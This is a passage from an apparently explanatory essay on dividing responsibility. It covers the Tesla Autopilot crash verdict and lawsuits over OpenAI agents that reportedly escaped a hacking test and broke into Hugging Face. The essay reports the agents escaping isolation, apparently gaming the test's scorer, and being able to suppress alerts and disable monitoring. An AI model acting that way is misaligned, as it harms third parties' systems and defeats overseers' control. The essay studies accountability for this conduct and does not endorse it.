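A later case in Florida divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

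Autopilot used trained neural networks to recognise lanes and vehicles. Tesla's employees decided which roads drivers could use it on, how it would check that drivers were paying attention, and how to describe it to buyers. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have allowed Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. Under Tesla's model, its choices would score 0 because the crash would have happened anyway. Under the plaintiffs' model, McGee looked away because he trusted Autopilot, so Tesla's choices could score 1. This is the kind of disagreement over models that Halpern has in mind.

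In August 2025, the jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. These percentages add to 100 because the jury had to divide a single sum, the $129 million it awarded for the victims' losses. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, so it owed about $243 million, or 74 per cent of all the damages awarded. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

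In February 2026, the judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal. The case gives only limited guidance on the imagined signal, because there the injured driver had no control over the system and the policy itself produced the dangerous timing.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The closest real parallel to the signal is the July 2026 breach that Hilbert uses as an example. AI agents escaped their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They remained active there for about two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

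Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face's investigators believe that an agent inferred the platform might hold solutions to the test and tried to get them instead of solving the assigned challenge. METR, whose investigation was published in August, concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. On either account, the agents sought a better score in a way the testers had not intended, much as the signal reduces waiting at the expense of safety. One difference is that OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time, so their behaviour was probably a product of earlier training.

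People had set the conditions under which the agent operated. In its August report, OpenAI said several models were involved, primarily an internal research model with reduced safeguards. The safety controls Hilbert describes were classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous activity. The operator switched them off to measure the agent's raw capability. That was a reasonable aim, since a test with the classifiers on might have measured the classifiers instead, but turning them off made isolation and monitoring much more important.

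The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed test environment and of ignoring or missing signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. If any one of them could have carried it out alone, each would score only 1/700 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. OpenAI's decision to run the test without adequate isolation would still score 1 if proper isolation would have prevented the attack. The security flaws at Hugging Face could also score 1, since the agents needed some way in. Few people would blame Hugging Face, the victim, as much as OpenAI, which is another reason not to treat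 the scores as measures of guilt.

Better monitoring would have helped only if it worked and someone acted on it. In its complaint, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This doesn't establish that any agent did so in July. In another incident on 20 September, OpenAI allegedly detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened, so stopping the run automatically might have helped more than detecting the escape sooner.

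### Who accepted responsibility

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents attacked Hugging Face. It has published reports on the breach, notified other affected organisations, and promised better isolation and monitoring. It has therefore accepted some duty to explain the breach and prevent further attacks, but it disputes the legal claims against it.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Both can be right, because probably nobody at OpenAI chose or predicted the attack, but a company that tests agents' hacking ability can foresee that they might hack something outside the test.

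The public may find OpenAI's description persuasive. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a person told an AI system to make money or an AI system told a person to. When the recipient independently decided to hack banks, participants assigned more causality and blame to the hacker, whether human or AI. That reaction is natural toward a person who commits a crime, but it is a poor guide to blame for an AI agent because it directs attention away from whoever set the task and removed the safeguards.

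Meta and Google attributed breaches in 2026 to a testing partner's set-up. If they are right, a correct set-up would have prevented the breaches, and the partner's mistake scores 1. But the developer's failure to check also scores 1 if a check would have revealed the mistake. Hiring a partner adds a contributor without lowering the developer's score, though it can reduce the developer's blame if the developer had good reason to trust the partner and no practical way to check its work. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the company says its main model was operating with reduced safeguards.

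### What officials and courts have done

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They wrote in a letter that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). In September, senators from both parties also demanded information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

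Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law, in the first lawsuit over the breach to draw wide attention. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group argues OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. The group is seeking no damages, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, so the court may not need to divide responsibility among OpenAI's employees. OpenAI called the breach serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

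A Senate subcommittee held a hearing the next day, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, favoured the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The rule is attractive because victims wouldn't have to reconstruct a company's internal decisions, but it doesn't specify who should pay when a developer, a testing partner and the owner of the insecure system all contributed.

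In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade-press report. California sued OpenAI several days later, on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the social value, and Porter's account of blame depends on much the same comparison.

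California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. According to California, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents by the time of the suit. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much higher if the court instead counted each person OpenAI misled, but the injunction probably matters more than the penalties.

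The figure of 80 is imperfect evidence of foreseeability because it isn't a count of successful attacks and some of the incidents happened after July. The earlier incidents support California's argument only if OpenAI knew, or should have known, about them before it ran the test. California says that agents took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, so it could matter when OpenAI found out.

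OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That objection may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

California named the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and left room to add up to 100 more that it has not yet identified. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law or created a public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.
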